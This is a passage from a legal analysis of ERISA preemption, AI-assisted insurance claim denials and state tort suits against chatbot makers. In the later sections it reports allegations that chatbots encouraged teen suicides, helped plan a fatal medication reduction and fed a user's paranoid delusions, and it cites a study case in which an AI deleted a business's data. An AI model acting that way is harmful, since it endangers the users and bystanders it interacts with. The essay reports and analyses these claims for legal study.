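Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, agreed that precedent required this result, but she called on Congress and the Court to revisit what an appeals judge had described as an "unjust and increasingly tangled ERISA regime." She agreed with the same judge that "virtually all state law remedies are preempted but very few federal substitutes are provided." She thought the Court was partly responsible because it had read ERISA's preemption broadly and the phrase "equitable relief" narrowly. Patients would have been much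 better off if it had made only one of these errors.

### Why "equitable relief" did not fill the gap

Courts of law, which typically awarded money damages, were once separate from courts of equity, which supervised trusts and issued orders such as injunctions. The Supreme Court has used this division to decide which remedies section 502(a)(3) allows.

In *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993), former employees of Kaiser Steel sued the actuary of their pension plan. They said the actuary had failed to account for the cost of early retirements, leaving the plan short of money and their pensions much smaller than promised. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It held that equitable relief meant the kinds of relief that courts of equity typically gave, which did not include compensatory damages.

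The employees had a good historical argument, because courts of equity could order compensation for a breach of trust, and ERISA borrows heavily from trust law. The majority answered that those courts could order all the relief available for a breach of trust, so the word "equitable" would exclude nothing under the employees' reading.

An insurer lost the next major case, *Great-West Life & Annuity Insurance Co. v. Knudson* (2002). A health plan had covered about $411,000 of Janette Knudson's medical bills after a car accident left her quadriplegic. She settled with the carmaker and others for $650,000, and the insurer demanded repayment under the plan's terms. The Court refused, again by five to four, because a demand that someone personally pay money owed under a contract was a legal claim. It could be equitable only if it sought particular funds or property in the defendant's possession,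 and Knudson did not hold the settlement money. The rule that protected Knudson hurt most patients with claims of their own, because someone who has lost wages after a wrongful denial cannot point to a particular fund in the insurer's hands that belongs to her.

The Court partly changed direction in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). CIGNA had replaced its employees' pension plan and misled them about the change. The trial judge rewrote the plan's terms and ordered CIGNA to pay benefits under them. The Supreme Court said that section 502(a)(3) could support relief of this kind, including money. Courts of equity had long been able to make a trustee pay for losses caused by a breach of duty, a remedy known as surcharge. The Court distinguished *Mertens* because the actuary in that case, unlike CIGNA, was not a fiduciary.

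In principle this could help patients considerably. In *Davila*, the Court had said that companies deciding benefit claims generally act as fiduciaries, and Ginsburg had already raised the possibility of compensation from them. But in *Amara* the Court left the lower courts to decide whether surcharge was appropriate on the facts, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether it is available at all.

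The Fourth Circuit limited the remedy in 2023, in *Rose v. PSA Airlines*, and the Sixth Circuit followed in July 2025. LexBlog's *Sixth Circuit Joins Fourth Circuit in Rejecting Surcharge as Equitable Remedy* (2025) describes the second case, *Aldridge v. Regions Bank*, in which managers at the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday lost pension benefits when the company went bankrupt. The court held that ERISA preempted their state claims and that they could not obtain surcharge. Like the Corcorans 33 years earlier, the managers were left without a remedy under either federal or state law. They asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and one of their questions, as listed in SCOTUSblog's *Aldridge v. Regions Bank*, was whether ERISA could leave them without one.

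Groom Law Group, which won the Fourth Circuit case, argues in *Sixth Circuit Embraces Fourth Circuit's Equitable Remedies Framework* that these rulings stop courts from expanding ERISA's remedies beyond what Congress authorized. Bray (2026), a University of Chicago scholar of remedies, argues in *Amicus Brief* that the courts rejecting surcharge have misread *Amara*. The federal government also sided with the managers on this point in August 2026. The *Plaintiff's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), filed in another ERISA appeal, quotes the government's view that surcharge "qualifies as 'equitable relief.'" Bray's reading seems closer to what the Court wrote in *Amara*, but it is harder to reconcile with the reasoning in *Mertens*.

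### An $8,000 treatment and a $900,000 loss

Suppose a health plan wrongly refuses to pay $8,000 for a treatment that a warehouse worker's doctor has ordered. She cannot afford it herself and develops a permanent disability that the treatment would have prevented. She loses $650,000 in earnings and needs $100,000 of home care that the plan does not cover. A jury would value her pain and suffering at $150,000, bringing her total losses to $900,000.

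According to the Congressional Research Service's *ERISA's Impact on Medical Malpractice and Negligence Claims Against Managed Care Plans* (2008), a state tort suit can produce compensatory, consequential and punitive damages, while a successful ERISA plaintiff gets the benefits due under the plan, reasonable lawyers' fees and court costs. The comparison below applies these remedies to the worker and adds surcharge.

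| Claim | What she could recover |
|---|---|
| State tort law, if ERISA did not preempt it | Up to $900,000 if she proves her case, and punitive damages if the conduct was egregious |
| ERISA claim for benefits | At most the $8,000 treatment, plus legal fees and costs |
| ERISA surcharge, where courts allow it | Possibly the $750,000 in lost earnings and home care, but probably nothing for pain and suffering |
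| ERISA surcharge, where courts reject it | Nothing |

The surcharge figure is uncertain. *Amara* discussed surcharge as a remedy for misled pension savers, and courts would have to extend it to a patient with a physical injury. Even if they did, *Corcoran* suggests that they would exclude emotional harm.

She may not recover even the $8,000. If the treatment can no longer help her, she has no bill for the plan to reimburse, just as the Corcorans had none. A wealthier patient could have paid the $8,000, avoided the disability and recovered the full amount in court. ERISA's main remedy therefore works best for patients who can afford treatment without their plan. A plan that wrongly denies care usually risks owing little more than the cost of that care.

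The outcome depends on where she gets her coverage. ERISA exempts plans run by governments and churches, and it does not cover policies people buy on their own. If she worked for the county, she could bring whatever claim her state recognizes against the same insurer for the same denial.

### Claims and state laws that survived

Patients could still bring medical malpractice claims in state court after ERISA. In *Dukes v. U.S. Healthcare* (1995), a widow said that her husband had died because doctors at his health maintenance organization (HMO), a plan that provides care through its own or affiliated doctors, failed to conduct a timely blood test. A couple said that an HMO doctor had ignored warning signs before their daughter was stillborn. The Third Circuit let both families pursue the HMO in state court because their claims concerned the quality of care, not a refusal to provide benefits.

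This distinction between quality and coverage can be hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service describes a later case in the same court, in which a mother left hospital 24 hours after giving birth, the longest stay her plan had approved in advance. Her baby fell ill the next day and died of an infection. The court treated the parents' challenge to the 24-hour policy as a claim about quality and sent it back to state court. The Corcorans lost their case, although they too had gone home because a plan would not approve a longer stay.

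In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a doctor who both treated a patient and decided what her HMO would cover. The Court called such decisions "mixed" because they combined eligibility and treatment, and held that the HMO did not act as an ERISA fiduciary when it made them through its doctors. Several lower courts and many patients hoped that this would allow state claims against insurers whenever a denial involved medical judgment, but in *Davila* the Court limited *Pegram* to cases in which the treating doctor or that doctor's employer makes the decision. An insurer that only reviews the file is making an eligibility decision, no matter how much medical judgment it uses.

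States can also let patients appeal a denial to an independent reviewer. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that let HMO members take disputes about medical necessity to an independent doctor, whose decision bound the HMO. The Court reasoned that the law regulated insurance and did not create a new kind of remedy. Outside review can prevent injuries if it happens quickly enough, but a patient who wins gets the treatment, not damages. The deemer clause also bars states from using their insurance laws to impose such review on self-funded plans.

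The Court has also narrowed its reading of "relate to" since the 1980s. In 1995 it upheld New York surcharges on hospital bills that made some insurers more expensive than others, and said that Congress had not meant to displace general health care regulation. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), it upheld an Arkansas law on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for health plans. The law required them to pay pharmacies at least what the pharmacies had paid for a drug. The Court held that section 514 does not preempt a state law that merely raises a plan's costs without forcing the plan to adopt a particular scheme of coverage.

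*Rutledge* gave states more room to regulate, but its limits are still in dispute. The Seventh Circuit left another Arkansas rule on pharmacy benefit managers in place (Law360, *ERISA Recap*, August 2026). Around the same time, a federal judge blocked an Illinois drug pricing law, finding that it almost certainly conflicted with federal law (Bilyk 2026, *IL prescription drug 'affordability' law conflicts with fed law, judge says*). In September, the Sixth Circuit kept Kentucky's lawsuit against pharmacy benefit managers out of state court because the companies had at least plausible preemption arguments (Law360, *ERISA Recap*, September 2026).

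These cases concern how states regulate drug coverage and the companies that manage it, and none restores a patient's claim for damages. Courts still use ERISA to block private suits over payment for care. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that ERISA barred out-of-network medical providers from suing a plan administrator over spoken promises about reimbursement (Santiago, 2026, *Court blocks provider lawsuit against Blue Cross over reimbursement*).

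## What followed from the missing ERISA remedy

The missing remedy weakens the incentive for careful review, as the judges in *Corcoran* feared. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to cover 1,000 treatments in a year, each costing $8,000, and patients successfully challenge 5% of these denials.

| Illustrative numbers | Patients recover benefits only | Patients also recover $200,000 each in damages |
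|---|---|---|
| Benefits the insurer owed | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Benefits it pays after 50 successful challenges | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Damages it pays | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| Effect of the wrongful denials on the insurer | Saves $7,600,000 | Loses $2,400,000 |

Legal fees change the first result only slightly. If all 50 patients had to sue, and a court made the insurer pay $20,000 toward each patient's legal fees, the insurer would still be $6.6 million ahead. Even if all 1,000 patients challenged their denials and won, the insurer would owe only the $8 million it should have paid from the start, plus any fees. If patients could also recover damages, the denials would stop saving money once damages averaged $152,000 per successful patient.

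An insurer can respond to this incentive without deciding to cheat anyone. Any company that reviews thousands of claims makes mistakes, and it has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. Suppose better review would cost $1 million a year and prevent all 1,000 wrongful denials. An insurer that owes only benefits would lose $8.6 million by paying for it, while one that also owes damages would gain $1.4 million.

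The example leaves out some things that make denials less attractive. An untreated patient may need more expensive care later, which the same plan may have to cover, and an employer whose workers complain can change insurers. In a self-funded plan, the employer keeps the savings from a denial, so the company reviewing the claims gains only indirectly, by keeping the employer's business. The example also leaves out a drawback of damages. Patients would sue over some correct denials too, and insurers might approve useless care to avoid those suits.

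### Figures on denials and appeals

Real figures are available for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people in Medicare, the federal program mainly for those aged 65 and over. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that in 2023 these insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization (approval of care in advance) and denied 3.2 million. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Roughly one denial in ten was reversed, about twice the rate in the made-up example.

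The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 80%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals may succeed only because a doctor sends in a missing document. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

The Medicare figures also cannot establish that employer plans under ERISA follow a similar pattern, though it would not be surprising if they did. Medicare Advantage members are mostly older than workers in employer plans, and they have a separate federal appeals process.

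In May 2025, a researcher asked 2,569 American adults what they would do after a coverage denial, which provides some evidence on how ERISA's limits might affect patients' willingness to sue. Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025) reports that only 6% would be content with the treatment alone. People earning $50,000 or less were 13 percentage points less likely than wealthier respondents to pursue a case without damages, and 11 points less likely if they might not recover their legal costs.

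These answers are about a hypothetical dispute, and someone who wants damages might still sue for the treatment if that were the only remedy available. The income gap is plausible, though, because a poorer patient has less money to risk on a lawyer. Lawyers also have little reason to take a case when the most the patient can win is an $8,000 treatment and the judge may not award fees.

Under the statute and the case law, ERISA denies patients compensation for their injuries, regardless of these figures. It seems reasonable to infer from the incentive that ERISA also causes more wrongful denials, but neither the Medicare data nor the survey tests this or indicates how large the effect might be. A better test would compare an insurer's decisions for private employees with its decisions for county employees, who keep their state claims, after adjusting for differences in their health and benefits.

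### The case for uniform administration

Defenders of ERISA preemption argue that it makes health coverage cheaper to provide, so more employers offer it. American Action Forum's *Primer* makes this argument and notes that ERISA plans covered more than 133 million people in 2020.

*ERISA at 50* (Spiegel and Fronstin, 2024) reports on focus groups with more than a dozen benefits executives at large companies, which together employed over 600,000 people. All of them praised preemption. One said that losing it would be "like turning a single benefit plan into 50 benefit plans" and would mean doubling the staff or hiring consultants. Another, at an insurance company, thought it unfair for a worker in Colorado to get different benefits from a colleague in New Jersey. The executives also said that a single national plan gave them more bargaining power with vendors and more freedom to experiment,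 for example by directing patients to hospitals that specialize in their condition.

This is good evidence of what large employers want, but much weaker evidence of how much preemption saves. The Employee Benefit Research Institute ran the focus groups with the American Benefits Council, which represents large employers. Not all the executives had calculated what losing preemption would cost. The executives were still committed to offering health benefits, and if states gained more power over their plans, they expected to watch what competitors did before deciding how to respond.

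Employers' behavior offers some further support. According to Roosevelt Forward, about 6% of plans were self-insured in 1974, while roughly two-thirds of covered workers are in self-insured plans today. The first figure counts plans and the second counts workers, but the growth has clearly been large, and self-insurance appeals to employers partly because it avoids state insurance law. It is harder to show that preemption led employers to offer coverage they would not otherwise have offered. American Action Forum itself cites a survey in which 51% of employees said they stay in their jobs because of their health insurance, so employers would have a strong reason to offer it even under less convenient rules.

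Most of the executives' complaints are about states telling plans what to cover and how to operate. But if Congress created a single federal claim for damages, a company could still run one plan under one set of rules. Damages and legal fees would make the plan more expensive, and workers would probably bear part of that cost through higher premiums or lower wages. The added cost is a legitimate objection to damages, but it is separate from the case for uniformity.

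### Attempts to restore a remedy

Several states, including Texas, passed managed care liability laws. In 2004, *Davila* largely blocked patients in ERISA plans from suing under them. After that, only Congress or the Supreme Court could restore damages for a wrongful denial for these patients.

Congress had already tried to change ERISA. In the late 1990s, lawmakers proposed a Patients' Bill of Rights, but Roosevelt Forward says the effort collapsed amid fears of frivolous lawsuits and higher premiums, and because of President Clinton's impeachment. In 2001, the Senate and the House each passed a version that would have let patients recover damages in some cases. The House version, which President George W. Bush supported, restricted lawsuits more tightly, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text.

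The Affordable Care Act of 2010 left ERISA's limits on damages in place but improved appeals. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), the Act set minimum federal standards for insurers' internal appeals and gave people with private coverage the option of external review, in which someone independent of the plan reconsiders a denial. States such as Illinois already required external review for insurance policies, and the Act extended it to self-funded plans.

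External review can help a patient more than a lawsuit can. In the earlier example, a quick reversal of the denial would have prevented the warehouse worker's disability. But the reviewer decides only what the plan must cover, so a late decision would leave her without compensation for her lost wages and pain.

Frank Wurzbacher's case, discussed at a Senate hearing in 1998, shows that an insurer can reverse a denial too late to help the patient. He was being treated for prostate cancer when his employer changed insurers. According to Roosevelt Forward, the new insurer refused to cover the injections that were controlling the disease, but offered full coverage for surgical castration. He could not afford the injections, so he had the surgery. Soon afterwards the insurer approved the injections, which he no longer needed.

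External review also weakens the incentive to deny care but doesn't remove it. In the made-up example, if easier appeals raised the share of wrongful denials that are successfully challenged from 5% to 50%, the insurer's saving would fall from $7.6 million to $4 million. That would be a large improvement for patients, but the insurer would still save money on every wrongful denial that nobody challenged.

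### AI tools and the cost of denying a claim

Insurers now use AI for many tasks, including claims review. KFF cites a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in which 84% of 93 insurers said they used AI or machine learning. Most of this use is for purposes other than denials. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four plans used AI to approve requests, which can reduce delays, while 8 to 12% used it to support denials.

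Automation affects the incentive mainly by making denials cheaper to produce. Paying a doctor to examine the file behind a $100 test is rarely worthwhile, but software can check thousands of such claims at little cost. AI might also raise the share of denials that patients challenge, since KFF notes that patients and their doctors can use it to write appeals.

Some states have responded by requiring human review. Illinois, for instance, does not let an automated process alone decide that care is medically unnecessary. But most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, and KFF expects ERISA to preempt these laws for such plans. ERISA's own rules require a "full and fair" review of every claim, but as of May 2026 the Labor Department had not explained how that requirement applies to AI.

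The department can still act against careless automation. It recently accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without considering whether each patient needed the care. The resulting settlement created a fund for patients whose claims the company had improperly denied. This is evidence that officials can recover money for patients without private lawsuits, at least when the department brings a case.

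### The ERISA suit over Cigna's PxDx

Patients have also sued insurers over these tools. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, is about PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that identifies claims for treatments that do not match preset criteria. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

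Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and applies to common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. It also said the review happens only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. If that is right, the usual injury is an unexpected bill. ERISA handles that injury fairly well because the patient can recover the unpaid benefit. This makes the case quite different from the Corcorans'.

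Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the suit continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he let them try again. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they offered no evidence in reply.

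The other three could continue with a claim for breach of fiduciary duty under section 502(a)(3). They alleged Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the system to issue the denials. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

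Drozd also let two of the plaintiffs pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law, based on a state statute that allows only a physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He held that section 514 would ordinarily preempt the claim, because it concerned the processing of benefits, but that ERISA's savings clause protected it. He reasoned that the statute regulates insurance because Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that leaves these decisions to software.

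The ruling on state law is less secure than it may seem, because Drozd did not consider whether ERISA's exclusive remedies defeat the state claim. Under *Davila*, they can do so even if the savings clause protects the underlying state law, but Cigna chose not to make that argument. Drozd's reasoning also would not help members of self-funded plans. The plaintiffs are seeking unpaid benefits, restitution and an order to stop the practice, so even a complete victory would not establish that patients can recover damages for physical harm.

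The case is moving slowly. In August 2026 the two sides submitted a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which would give the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask to represent a wider class of patients. Written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

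### The Medicare suits over nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, so ERISA does not apply. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare stopped covering Lokken's rehabilitation after about 19 days and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company relied on nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. They say UnitedHealth made employees follow the estimates even when patients' doctors disagreed.

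UnitedHealthcare denies this. A spokesperson quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps the company tell families and caregivers what assistance a patient may need. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. The figure refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it has the same weakness as the 80% figure for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

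Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue without completing Medicare's four-level appeals process, which none of them had done (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth made the process practically impossible to complete. According to the complaint, the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that no patient ever received a final decision to take to court. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

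He then ruled that the Medicare Act preempted five of the seven state claims. The Act says that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override "any State law or regulation" on those plans, apart from laws on licensing and solvency. Before 2003, it overrode only state rules inconsistent with the federal ones. The preempted claims included insurance bad faith and negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety statute as carelessness. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith implied in every contract survived because a court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents, which said that UnitedHealthcare's clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

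Humana, another Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The Congressional Research Service reports that both courts found that federal law preempted the plaintiffs' claims under state consumer protection statutes but not their contract claims.

These patients still have a state contract claim over their benefits, which *Pilot Life* would probably have denied them under ERISA. The claim may not be worth much to people who were physically injured, because contract law rarely compensates for pain or distress. The Lokken plaintiffs have proposed measuring damages partly by how much customers overpaid for their insurance, given how UnitedHealth allegedly handled claims. That would amount to a partial refund of premiums, which would do little for a family that says a denial led to a death.

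In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. By August the parties were disputing the refund theory. UnitedHealth wanted to add a filed-rate defense, which generally bars damages based on prices a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had known about the theory for months. As of August, no court had decided whether any of the three insurers had used these tools unlawfully.

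## What state law now offers people harmed by AI

The federal statutes that limit suits against health insurers do not cover chatbot conversations, so people who say a chatbot injured them can ask a jury for full damages under state law. So far the leading suits have produced settlements and early rulings, not verdicts. Preemption would eliminate these claims when courts have only begun to test them, even though companies have paid to settle some.

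### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the suits that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become addicted to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024 she sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the app. The two founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there.

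In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. Garcia could pursue claims for products liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because she did not find the company's conduct outrageous enough. Goldman goes through the ruling claim by claim in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and disagrees with most of it.

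She also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for harm caused by whatever others build with it. Frontier developers sell their models to many other businesses, so such a rule could expose them to large losses.

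In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia*, along with suits by families in several other states, before any jury heard it. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

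The best-known suit against OpenAI is still pending. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company blamed misuse of ChatGPT and invoked limits on its liability.

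In *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026) grouped *Raine* with other suits over ChatGPT in February so that one San Francisco court could manage them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists twelve cases in the group. The cases were undecided at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

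Plaintiffs keep filing new suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe thirteen complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while knowing that its products were harmful. The private plaintiffs include the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died by suicide. The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

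### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about what the app expressed.

Goldman thinks this distinction makes no sense. In his view, products liability covers only physical goods, and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says to users. His second point is true of some alleged defects. A court would have to read the conversation to assess a chatbot design that continues a story after a user mentions suicide, but it would not need to read any conversations to decide whether an app should ask for a user's age.

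If courts decide that chatbots are services, families can still sue for negligence, but they would lose some advantages of product liability claims. The Raines have made both kinds of claim. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test focuses on the product's behavior, so the family need not show which decision inside OpenAI was careless. California also offers a second test, under which plaintiffs show that a design caused the injury and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which considerably helps plaintiffs who cannot see how a model works.

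### Duties to users and to strangers

On the duty to users, Conway reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. Most of the suits by users' families will probably depend more on breach and causation than on duty.

Strangers have a harder time because, under the traditional common law rule, a person has no duty to control someone else or to warn of that person's crimes unless a special relationship exists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists have such a relationship with their patients and must use reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. Plaintiffs now want courts to impose a similar duty on AI companies.

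The most important test may come from lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs in seven suits accuse OpenAI of negligently failing to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning." Thirty more people who were present, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

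In response to a similar claim over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument about knowledge would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account. The argument about duty might still succeed, because knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Courts may also worry that a broad duty would lead companies to report thousands of users who would never have hurt anyone.

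The Tumbler Ridge families also claim that ChatGPT was defective. This claim avoids the problem of a duty to warn, because a manufacturer can be liable to bystanders. If a car's brakes are defective, a pedestrian it hits can sue the manufacturer, just as an injured driver can. But the families would have to show that ChatGPT's design contributed to the shooting, not only that OpenAI failed to call the police.

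The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, makes that kind of claim. Her son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a related suit to proceed alongside the one in state court but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

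### When the user's own act causes the harm

In most of these cases, a person acted between the chatbot's words and the injury. Courts traditionally treated a suicide or a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. Many now make an exception when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a jail that leaves a suicidal prisoner unwatched is not excused from liability because he killed himself. Families argue that the same reasoning applies to a company whose product keeps encouraging a user after he has mentioned suicide.

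Chat logs can help families with the other part of causation, whether the death would have happened anyway, because they record everything the product wrote and when. The father of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, and he believes these conversations convinced his son he would suffer. Although the logs can prove what Mathias read, they can't prove whether he would have acted differently without it.

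### How jurors divide the blame

A jury that finds the company careless may also blame the user, the victim or the AI system itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four written cases, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself.

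Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) put some blame on the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company.

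Part of this shift is arithmetic, since everyone else's percentage rises when one party drops out. The researchers also checked whether the victim's or the user's percentage rose more than proportionally, which it did in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table applies that participant's second answer to a $100,000 loss and compares the result with what it would have been if the company had absorbed the AI's share.

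| | Company absorbs the AI's 15% | Participant's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's fault | 10% | 25% |
| Company's fault | 55% | 30% |
| User's fault | 35% | 45% |
| Victim recovers if everyone pays | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Victim recovers if the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Victim recovers if the user has no money and the company must cover the user's share | $90,000 | $75,000 |

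The last row shows the effect of joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly.

They also tested whether jurors would change their findings to get around a harsh liability rule. Some participants learned, for example, that a victim who was at least 50% at fault would get nothing. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned of such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Across all the rules, the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold was 3.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own.

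A real trial could turn out differently, because the study's participants did not deliberate together or hear lawyers argue. A competent lawyer for the victim would tell the jury to treat the AI's mistakes as the company's. None of the four cases involved a suicide or a shooting. Still, the study suggests that some jurors will reduce a victim's award partly because they blame the AI, which cannot pay damages.

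### State statutes on AI liability

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants can still raise other defenses. A developer, for example, can argue that it could not have foreseen the injury, that its product did not cause it, or that someone else, such as the user, was partly at fault.

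A second California law, Senate Bill 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In the earlier chatbot example, the law would settle much of the argument over what reasonable care requires, but the parents would still have to prove that the violation caused their son's injury.

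Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado statute on discrimination suits over decisions that automated systems materially influenced. The statute divides fault between the system's developer and the business that used it according to how much each was to blame.

Some state legislators want to limit liability instead. An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, Senate Bill 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms," such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have left victims of a developer's ordinary carelessness without damages in the cases where the most people were hurt. A state can therefore create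 a gap in liability even if Congress does nothing.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot's answers are generated by the company's own model. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two members of Congress who wrote the law, have said it does not cover generative AI, though a developer could argue that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

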